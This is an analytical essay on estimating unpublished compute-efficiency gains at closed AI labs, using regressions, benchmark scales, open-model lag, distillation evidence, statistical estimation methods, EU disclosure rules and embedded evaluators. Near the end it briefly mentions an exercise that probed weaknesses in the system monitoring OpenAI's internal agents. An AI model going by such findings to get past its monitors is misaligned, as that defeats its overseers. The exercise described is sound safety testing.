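OpenAI's effect of 0.805 corresponds to a compute advantage of 10^(0.805/0.789), or about 10 times, over small developers. The standard error of 0.692 makes this estimate nearly useless. The 95% range for the effect is −0.55 to 2.16, which converts to a compute advantage of 0.2 to about 550 times. OpenAI might be five times less efficient than a small developer or hundreds of times more efficient. The compute range is rough, because the conversion treats β as exact.

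The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. All three companies trained their models with far more compute than the small developers did, so a modest error in β causes a large error in the estimated company effect. If compute raises scores slightly more than Mertens and colleagues estimated, then it explains more of OpenAI's scores, and OpenAI's company-specific advantage is smaller. Mertens and colleagues found strong evidence that company-specific advantages exist, but we can't tell from their data whether the leading closed labs have a large one.

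### Errors in the compute estimates

Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from Alan D. Thompson's website, LifeArchitect.ai, for 16 models whose developers had not disclosed the necessary figures. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. Some are good, though. For example, Thompson estimated that Grok-3 had about 3 trillion parameters months before Elon Musk gave the same figure.

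However, Thompson based the compute estimate for Grok-3 partly on the model's benchmark results, which makes a regression of benchmark results on compute partly circular. Suppose a lab has a secret method that gets as much from 10²⁶ operations as other labs get from 10²⁷. Someone who estimates compute from the model's scores will guess that the lab used 10²⁷ operations. The regression will then attribute the high scores to compute instead of the secret method.

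GPT-4.5 shows how much an error of this kind could matter. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, while Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a tenth as much. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, compute's contribution to the total improvement of 2.5 falls by 0.789, from 2.9 to 2.1. Compute then explains most of the improvement rather than all of it, and everything else adds 0.4 instead of subtracting 0.4.

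Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models and concluded that scale was still the main source of frontier progress. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2%. That is about 1.8 log-odds higher than Llama 2 70B, and they attribute 1.5 of the gain to compute. Their table contains a mistake, since it gives the total as 2.5 but its four parts add up to 1.2.

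A more serious problem is that the check meant to confirm the main result relies on an overestimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 10^25.8 operations. The formula gives that figure if all 671 billion parameters process every token, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion per token. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 19 times lower. With that figure and the same coefficients, the contribution of compute drops from 1.5 to about 0.5, and most of the gain must come from better methods or data. A proper correction would adjust every mixture-of-experts model and fit the formula again, which would also change the coefficients.

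If an analyst counts a mixture-of-experts model's idle parameters as active, they overestimate the compute used to train it. They also mistake the reduction in compute from the largest widely adopted change to the transformer for an increase in scale.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer. The exclusion was sensible for a study of training compute, but it left out one of the most important advances of the period, training models to reason. OpenAI kept its method for this training secret. When the researchers put the ten models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

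### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress with 38 benchmarks instead of one. A single benchmark is useful only for a year or two, because models at first fail nearly all of it and later pass nearly all of it. To cover a longer time, the researchers placed 179 models and all the benchmarks on one scale with the formula

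score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with different units.

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from other factors by assuming that C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the value of additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data for this estimate.

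| Family | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The average k is 0.168. Among frontier models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for this factor, mainly because k is uncertain. A lower k means compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 had such a low k and were more suspicious of the estimate based on that model.

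Like the older perplexity-based trend, this estimate includes the effect of secret methods but cannot separate it from that of better data or later training. It also requires an estimate of training compute, so it shares the problem that such estimates can be missing or wrong for closed models.

Using Meta's models to estimate k for everyone has another problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, which means that the transformer changed k as well as b. If a closed lab had a secret architecture whose advantage also grew with scale, applying Meta's k to its models would give a misleading rate of progress. Ho and colleagues recognize that k may change but had too little data to test it.

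Comparing the two studies does not reliably show how much labs gain from private methods. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold shared gain over roughly 20 months, or about 3.5-fold a year. The other study's 6-fold yearly gain includes private methods as well. But the studies used different models and tests, and the 6-fold estimate has a range of 1 to 50, which includes 3.5, so the difference could easily be zero.

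### Closed and open models with similar scores

For some models, Epoch AI publishes both a score on its capabilities index and an estimate of training compute. These figures allow a direct comparison between closed models and open-weight ones that scored about as well or slightly better.

| Model | Access | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 130.0 |
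| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | Open | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The updated DeepSeek-V3, released only a month after GPT-4.5, nearly matched it with about 115 times less compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about 11 times less, though it appeared more than five months later. In both pairs the closed model used more compute than the open one, the opposite of what one would expect if closed labs had a large secret advantage in efficiency.

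Comparing these six models doesn't settle the question, however. GPT-4.5 may have been unusually inefficient, as the regression also suggests. A larger model may have strengths that the benchmarks don't measure. If an open developer trained on a closed model's outputs, the compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the closed model. The comparison also can't include the latest closed models in the data, because Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

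### How far open models lag

Another indirect measure, which requires no estimate of compute, is how long open models take to catch up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

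*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. It measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, adds two more recent results on particular skills.

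| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | o1-preview and an updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
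| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era, but that trend rests on only three eras, and Epoch AI's figures for the whole index rose slightly. Both groups warn that benchmarks can overstate open models' abilities. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to improve on public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their own work. Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so the lag behind what they have internally may be longer.

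The Rosetta Stone figures can be used to convert such a lag roughly into compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. Four months of progress is therefore about 0.18 units, which a developer could make up by using about 3 times as much compute (e^(0.18/0.168)). Making up seven months would take about 7 times as much. If open and closed developers had equal compute, the lag would suggest that the closed labs' methods and data were 3 to 7 times as efficient.

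But open and closed developers do not have equal compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. A tenfold difference in training compute would be enough to explain the whole lag without secret methods. Closed labs could still have such methods if open developers are making up for the disadvantage by learning from closed models' outputs.

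### Does fast catch-up mean that data drives progress?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a stronger conclusion from the four-month lag. His June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* argued that open models catch up quickly because data is "the real driver of progress". A rival can collect data by asking a closed model questions and saving the answers, but it can't learn the model's architectural details or training tricks that way. Patel reasoned that if those details were responsible for most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

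Patel counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. A model attempts a task many times, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and the developer trains the model to make similar attempts more likely. The model must already have some chance of success, so companies also pay experts to demonstrate tasks as specific as reformatting old documents in Word. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions.

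Making models larger would not close this gap. In a scaling law of the form L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, infinitely many parameters would remove only the term A/Nᵅ, and Patel calculates that the model would still need about a tenth of the original data to reach the same loss. He concludes that people must learn in a fundamentally different way.

This part of the essay suggests that much better learning methods are possible, so the field has not run out of ideas worth finding. It also suggests that the labs have not found a method close to human efficiency, since a lab that had one would have little reason to spend so heavily on expert examples. Labs might still spend this much if they had a secret architecture that was 2 or 5 times more efficient.

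Patel's inference from the short lag is less secure, because a rival can benefit from a secret architecture without learning what it is. Suppose a closed lab finds a design that makes training three times as efficient and uses it to build a stronger model. A competitor then trains an ordinary transformer on that model's answers and nearly matches it four months later. The competitor has copied only data, but the data was good because of the new architecture. Fast catch-up therefore shows that a model's abilities transfer easily, whatever their source.

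Distillation is effective enough to make this a serious possibility. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on outputs from its reasoning model R1. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. About 4 billion tokens of outputs can be enough for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one party sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to uncover how it works.

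Ho roughly estimates that distillation can improve compute efficiency several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The gains vary greatly by subject. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA, a test of advanced science, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. Small models also retain less of the teacher's ability. The score on the competition test fell to 28.9% for the distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Distillation is also unlikely to provide all of a model's reasoning ability, since developers usually need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

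Rivals can also rediscover a method. After OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it had trained the model, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. In both cases the original release showed that the problem could be solved, so others knew where to direct their effort. According to Cloutier and colleagues, other labs in each era identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

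Rediscovering methods still takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little need to do if they could copy finished methods. An architectural trick may also be harder to rediscover than reasoning was, because users could see that o1 took time to think before it answered. A rival would see no such sign if a closed lab changed its normalization or residual connections.

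Staff who change employers can carry the kind of detail that Patel says rivals cannot copy. Ho gives the example of researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral. The Chinese companies that now make most of the leading open models probably learn less this way. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Information can still spread through conversations between researchers at different companies.

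Open developers also have their own ideas, such as latent attention and Kimi Delta Attention, so they may not need to copy every advance to keep up. If they find different tricks of similar value, the lag will stay short even though neither side knows all of the other's methods. Patel's argument is therefore mainly evidence against large architectural advantages that a closed lab can keep for years. It is much weaker evidence against secrets that spread within months or that several companies find separately, and there could still be many of these.

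Future restrictions on access may show how much open developers depend on distillation. Ho notes that frontier labs could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. If open models then fell further behind, that would suggest that training on closed models' outputs had kept the gap smaller. Outsiders still could not tell from this whether the closed models were stronger because of better data or a better architecture.

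## How can an analyst correct for what is not published?

Outsiders can work out how much hidden progress it would take to change their conclusions, even though they cannot reconstruct a secret architecture from a model's scores or from how quickly rivals catch up. One way to do this has five steps: matching output to effort, correcting for delay, estimating the unseen ideas, weighing releases that contain nothing new, and reporting r as a range. The statistical methods come mostly from insurance, wildlife biology and population surveys, where people often have to estimate what they cannot count. The examples use invented numbers unless a source is named.

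### Matching output to effort

The right unit depends on the claim. An analyst can count ideas to test whether few new ones exist, but estimating r requires compute-efficiency gains, preferably measured in doublings.

Each gain also needs a stated training scale, because some gains grow with scale. According to the figures in Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 2.7 doublings at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.7 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If cumulative research effort had doubled five times between the two designs, r would be 0.53 at the smaller scale and 0.94 at the larger one, even though the research was the same.

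Effort and output must come from the same group of labs, because dividing public output by the whole industry's effort makes r too low. One option is to study only the developers that publish in detail. If their cumulative effort doubled three times while their designs became 4 times as efficient (two doublings), their r is 2 divided by 3, or about 0.67. The closed labs' unpublished work does not affect this calculation.

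This method works badly if ideas move between the open and closed developers. If techniques worth half a doubling came from people who used to work at closed labs, the open developers' own research produced only 1.5 doublings, and r falls to 0.5. The result also may not apply to the closed labs, which have more chips and less need to save memory.

### Correcting for delay

An analyst can estimate how many innovations labs first used in a given year by dividing the number known so far by the share that outsiders usually know after that much time. Suppose older cases suggest that outsiders normally know of only 30% of a year's innovations by the end of that year, 60% a year later and 80% a year after that. If an analyst at the end of 2026 knows of 8 innovations from 2024, 6 from 2025 and 3 from 2026, the corrected estimate is 10 for each year, with no decline.

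| Year of first use | Known at the end of 2026 | Share normally known by then | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| 2025 | 6 | 60% | 10 |
| 2026 | 3 | 30% | 10 |
| 2026, if labs now disclose half as much in the first year | 3 | 15% | 20 |

Insurers use a similar calculation, the chain-ladder method, to estimate the cost of accidents that customers have not yet reported. Epidemiologists made this kind of correction to AIDS case counts in the 1980s, because doctors' reports could arrive months or years after a diagnosis.

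The main weakness of this correction, shown in the last row of the table, is that it assumes labs disclose their work as quickly as they used to. If first-year disclosure has fallen from 30% to 15%, the same three innovations imply that labs made 20 in 2026, twice as many as in the previous year. An analyst cannot tell from the count alone whether disclosure has slowed.

Waiting helps only if the labs eventually disclose their work. Suppose they made 20 innovations in 2026 and have permanently halved the share they disclose at every stage. Outsiders will know of 3 at the end of 2026, 6 a year later and 8 a year after that. They would see the same numbers if the labs had made 10 innovations and disclosed them at the old rate. The correction therefore estimates how many innovations will eventually be disclosed, given the old pattern, and excludes those that never will be.

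Small counts add further uncertainty. If labs made 10 innovations and each had a 30% chance of becoming known in the first year, there would be about a 92% chance that outsiders learned of between 1 and 5. Estimating the total by dividing that count by 30% would give anywhere from 3 to 17.

The analyst also needs the date a lab first used each technique, and has to decide what counts as disclosure. For GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design, the lag between use and disclosure was ten months if a leak counts, but OpenAI has still not confirmed the design. Outsiders usually have only the release date, which comes after first use and so makes the lag look too short. Companies have better dates in their own records. According to Brinsa, METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

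### Estimating the unseen ideas from two lists

Capture–recapture, a method from wildlife biology, can estimate how many ideas have not been published. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and returns them to the lake, then catches a second batch and counts how many are marked. The basic formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is named after Frederick Lincoln, who used leg bands to estimate the number of North American ducks in 1930, and C. G. J. Petersen, a Danish fisheries biologist who marked fish in the 1890s.

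Capture-recapture can estimate the number of secret innovations, with leaks as the first sample and independent rediscovery as the second. Suppose leaks reveal 12 innovations in use at closed labs, outside researchers rediscover 15, and 9 are on both lists. Leaks then revealed 9 of the 15 rediscovered innovations, or 60%. If they also revealed 60% of all the labs' secret innovations, the total is 12 / 0.6, or 20. The two lists contain 18 distinct innovations, so an estimated 2 remain unseen. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 19.8, with a 95% range of about 18 to 23.

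That range accounts only for random variation. The formula also assumes that an idea's chance of leaking is unrelated to its chance of being rediscovered, which is unlikely because an obvious idea is easy to repeat in conversation and easy for someone else to find. The next example assumes that closed labs have 40 innovations, and the table gives the average number that would appear on each list.

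| Type of idea | True number | Leaked | Rediscovered | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Obscure | 30 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 15 | 8.7 |

The analyst sees almost the same figures as before and again estimates about 20, half the true number. The obvious ideas make up most of both lists, so the lists overlap heavily and look more complete than they are.

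C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming described this problem in 1949, when they compared official registers of births and deaths near Calcutta with a house-to-house survey. They recommended making separate estimates for more uniform groups and adding them up. In the example, this gives exactly the right totals, since 9 × 9 / 8.1 is 10 and 3 × 6 / 0.6 is 30. But the overlap between real lists is always a whole number. If one obscure idea were on both lists, the estimate for that group would be 18, and if none were, the formula would divide by zero. A third list, such as features found in open-weight releases, would let the analyst test for some of the dependence between lists, but the estimate would still leave out any idea that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

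Other errors make the estimate too high. Once a leak has described an idea, outsiders have no reason to find it for themselves, which reduces the overlap. The analyst can also miss a match when the same technique has two names. Missing one of the nine matches would raise the estimate from 20 to 22.5.

Compiling the second list is the hardest part, because an idea belongs on it only if a closed lab uses it, and closed labs seldom confirm that. Six of the 15 rediscovered innovations never leaked. If closed labs don't use three of those six, the second list should have 12 entries and the estimate drops to 16. The method is therefore much more useful for checking a claim that nearly everything has come out than for finding the actual number of secrets.

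### Weighing releases that contain nothing new

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a release with nothing new should lower the estimated chance of a large secret. The earlier example with gpt-oss left out one complication, that outsiders might mistake a minor feature for a major one. Suppose the analyst again starts at 50%, and puts the probability of a release with nothing new at 0.6 for a lab with a large hidden advance and at 0.95 for a lab without one. After such a release, the probability of a hidden advance is

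(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39

The release lowers it only from 50% to 39%. A release with an apparently major new feature would have raised it to 89%, so such a feature would be much stronger evidence than its absence.

The 0.6 is the weak point because it is a judgment about how a company protects its secrets. The final probability would be 24% with a value of 0.3 and 49% with a value of 0.9. An analyst can at least use a lower value for a flagship model than for a small model that the lab designed for release.

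Several releases from the same lab are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three independent releases would lower the probability to 20%. But if the lab has a policy of removing its best methods from everything it releases, the second and third add almost no information, and the probability stays near 39%.

Evidence from a release also becomes outdated, because it can reveal only what the lab knew when it fixed the design. If the lab has a 20% chance of making a large discovery each year, the 39% probability rises to 51% a year later.

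Outsiders may see an advance without recognizing it. A parameter file shows that gpt-oss has a learned bias in its attention, but not how much training compute the bias saves. To limit the influence of hindsight, the analyst should decide what counts as a large advance before examining the files, for example one that halves the compute needed for the same performance.

### Reporting r as a range

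In their experiment with public recipes, Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.89 doublings. If cumulative effort doubled five times over the same period, r is 1.89 divided by 5, or 0.38. If closed labs also have unpublished recipes worth another factor of 10, the total gain is 37-fold, or 5.21 doublings, and r is 1.04. The unpublished recipes would have to be worth a factor of about 8.6 for r to reach 1, the threshold for accelerating progress.

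The amount of effort is uncertain too, so the analyst should vary both.

| Hidden gain | r if effort doubled 4 times | r if effort doubled 5 times | r if effort doubled 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2-fold | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 10-fold | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

Reporting both values of r with their probabilities is more useful than reporting a single average. If the analyst gave the hidden factor of 10 a probability of 39% and no hidden gain a probability of 61%, the average r would be about 0.6, which describes neither case.

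The earlier steps do not give the hidden factor. In the two-list example, 2 innovations remained unseen. If each is worth 1.2, they contribute a factor of 1.44 and r is 0.48. If one is worth 10 instead, they contribute a factor of 12 and r is 1.09. A good estimate of the number of unseen innovations can therefore leave r almost as uncertain as before.

Multiplying 3.7 by 10 also assumes that hidden and public methods do not overlap. If the hidden methods multiply the gain by only 5 when combined with the public ones, r is 0.84, which is again below the threshold.

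The threshold applies to software as a whole, but the 3.7-fold gain covers only recipes. Patel and Han found a 15-fold gain when they changed both recipes and data. Over five doublings of effort, including the effort spent on data, that gives an r of 0.78, and a hidden factor of just over 2 would be enough to raise r to the threshold of 1. A forecaster who compares the recipe-only r of 0.38 with the threshold would therefore be too confident that progress will slow.

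This calculation also errs in the other direction, because it counts gains that came only from larger training runs as gains from research. If half of the 5.21 doublings behind an r of 1.04 appeared only because companies bought more chips, the r for research alone would be 0.52.

### Disclosures that would narrow the range

Outsiders do not need exact figures to narrow the range for r, because its width equals the uncertainty about the gain, in doublings, divided by the number of doublings of effort. In the example with five doublings of effort, a hidden gain between 1x and 10x leaves r between 0.38 and 1.04. If labs revealed only that the gain was between 2x and 4x, the range would shrink to 0.58–0.78.

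Delayed publication would help with the second step. A lab could describe each recipe two years after first using it, when open models have usually caught up with the model that used it. Outsiders would then have complete counts for older years and could check whether early disclosure had declined. Labs can object that good techniques last longer than two years, as OpenAI's alternating attention windows have. A lab could exempt techniques it still uses, but that would hide its most durable ideas, so it should at least disclose their number and combined value.

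A second option is an aggregate efficiency figure, such as the total gain from recipes since 2023, with no description of the methods. The figure is useful only if it specifies the test, the scale and the starting point. Anthropic once estimated that later training yielded efficiency gains of 3-fold a year. Ho points out that Anthropic called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning, and he doubts that the company meant it seriously. The figure should also cover a long period, because extrapolating from a short one can give implausible results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly five times less training compute. Extending that comparison over a year implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

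Companies sometimes release such numbers when asked. According to Wan and colleagues, several disclosed their training compute for the first time in their 2024 reports for the transparency index. But the researchers do not expect market forces to bring much more openness about data or compute, and think governments may need to intervene.

The labs' objection to publishing aggregate figures is reasonable. A rival that learned Anthropic had found a 10-fold gain would know that a much better method existed and might search for it, as several labs did after OpenAI released o1. Labs could reduce this risk by publishing a broad range a year or two late. Several labs could also give their figures to a trusted third party, which would publish only the median. Rivals would then not know which lab was ahead, though the median would hide an exceptional gain at one lab.

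Rerunning old recipes would give the best measurement. A lab could train four models with the same compute, one for each combination of old or new recipe and old or new data. It would repeat the experiment at several scales and publish only the ratios. This is Patel and Han's design, but with private recipes and much larger models. Ho says that Gundlach's team, which ran a similar experiment, had to keep its models small because it had little compute. A lab has far more compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so four runs of 10²³ operations each would use about 0.6% of that.

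Staff time could cost more than the chips, because old code may no longer run on new hardware and engineers would have to tune the old recipe as carefully as the new one. Otherwise, the new recipe would look better than it is. The ratios would also have some value to competitors. Outsiders would have to trust that the lab had run the comparison fairly, unless one of them could inspect it.

### What the EU code requires

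The European Union already has a way for officials to see confidential information about models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet legal duties that took effect in August 2025 under the EU's AI Act. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the European Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027.

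The code's *Model Documentation Form* asks for little about architecture. It recommends 20 words for a general description and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, so OpenAI's phrase "Transformer-style" would nearly meet that request. A separate item recommends 100 words on the main design specifications and the reasons for them.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
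|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture, about 20 words | yes | yes | yes |
| Main design specifications, about 100 words | yes | yes | no |
| Number of parameters | to two significant figures | as a range | as a range |
| Training process, about 400 words | yes | yes | no |
| Training compute | to two significant figures | to the nearest power of ten | no |

The form's highest range for parameters is "more than 1 trillion", so a model with the 1.8 trillion in the GPT-4 leak would fall in the same range as one ten times larger. The 400 words on training could identify the optimizer and the main stages, and another 200 explain why the developer made its main choices. Together these answers might reveal that a lab had abandoned the transformer, but not how much compute the new design saves, because the form has no question about efficiency gains.

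The code's safety and security chapter sets additional duties for providers of models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which include the most capable models. It calls for a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the AI Office can also request.

Officials do not receive any of this automatically. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office must request specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Helping forecasters measure the pace of architectural progress is probably not a sufficient reason for a request, though the Office might argue that it needs such information to judge risks. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets. The chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing some of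 their documentation, and it does not provide for statistics based on the forms.

Companies that build on a model get the 20-word description without going through the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. The code also requires signatories to update their documentation and keep earlier versions for 10 years after a model reaches the market. If the Office got access to several years of these records, it could date design changes much better than outsiders can.

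So far, the code seems to have had little effect on what companies disclose publicly about how they build models. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in their 2025 index, but most of the difference came from information about matters such as usage policies.

### Evaluators inside the labs

People who work inside a lab can examine far more than a form contains. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what it knows and what evaluators know. But it considers some information, such as compute and training information, too commercially sensitive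 to publish, and an analyst needs both to estimate r.

Bot Mutiny writes that METR, while studying how fast research at Anthropic was speeding up, saw estimates of algorithmic progress that it could not describe publicly. These estimates may not have separated architecture from data, but they were probably closer to the missing figure in the range for r than anything available outside the company. METR also had to leave out important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

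METR published some conclusions based on private data. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This helps forecasters because it rules out one rival explanation without revealing how much compute Anthropic used. METR also guessed, with much less confidence, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It could make a similar statement about architecture, but it gave no figures for individual stages of model training, and its task was to study the pace of research, not the source of each gain.

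The terms of access affect how much readers can rely on such statements. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier, more limited review, although it made no redactions. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on automated research, it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Those disclosures show readers where they have to trust METR, but readers still can't check its reasoning.

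Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews, did not test the unreleased models itself, and was not unanimous about its main conclusion. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Such a check could have helped outsiders estimate research effort, the other component of r.

Evaluators also have to protect their independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. The labs also worry that each additional person who learns a valuable method could later take it to a competitor.

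According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help competitors. This argument is stronger for withholding a recipe or a list of bottlenecks than for withholding a broad range that combines several years of gains. A rival could still learn from such a range how much its own methods might improve.

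OpenAI has also had embedded evaluators since late 2026. They too can report on architecture only if their assignment covers it and the company lets them publish an efficiency figure. Outside work at OpenAI has had other aims. For example, Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents.

A forecaster would only need an embedded evaluator to report whether a lab's unpublished recipes since 2023 are worth a factor nearer to 2 or nearer to 10, without describing any of the methods. With five doublings of effort, a factor of 2 puts r at about 0.58, and a factor of 10 puts it at about 1.04.
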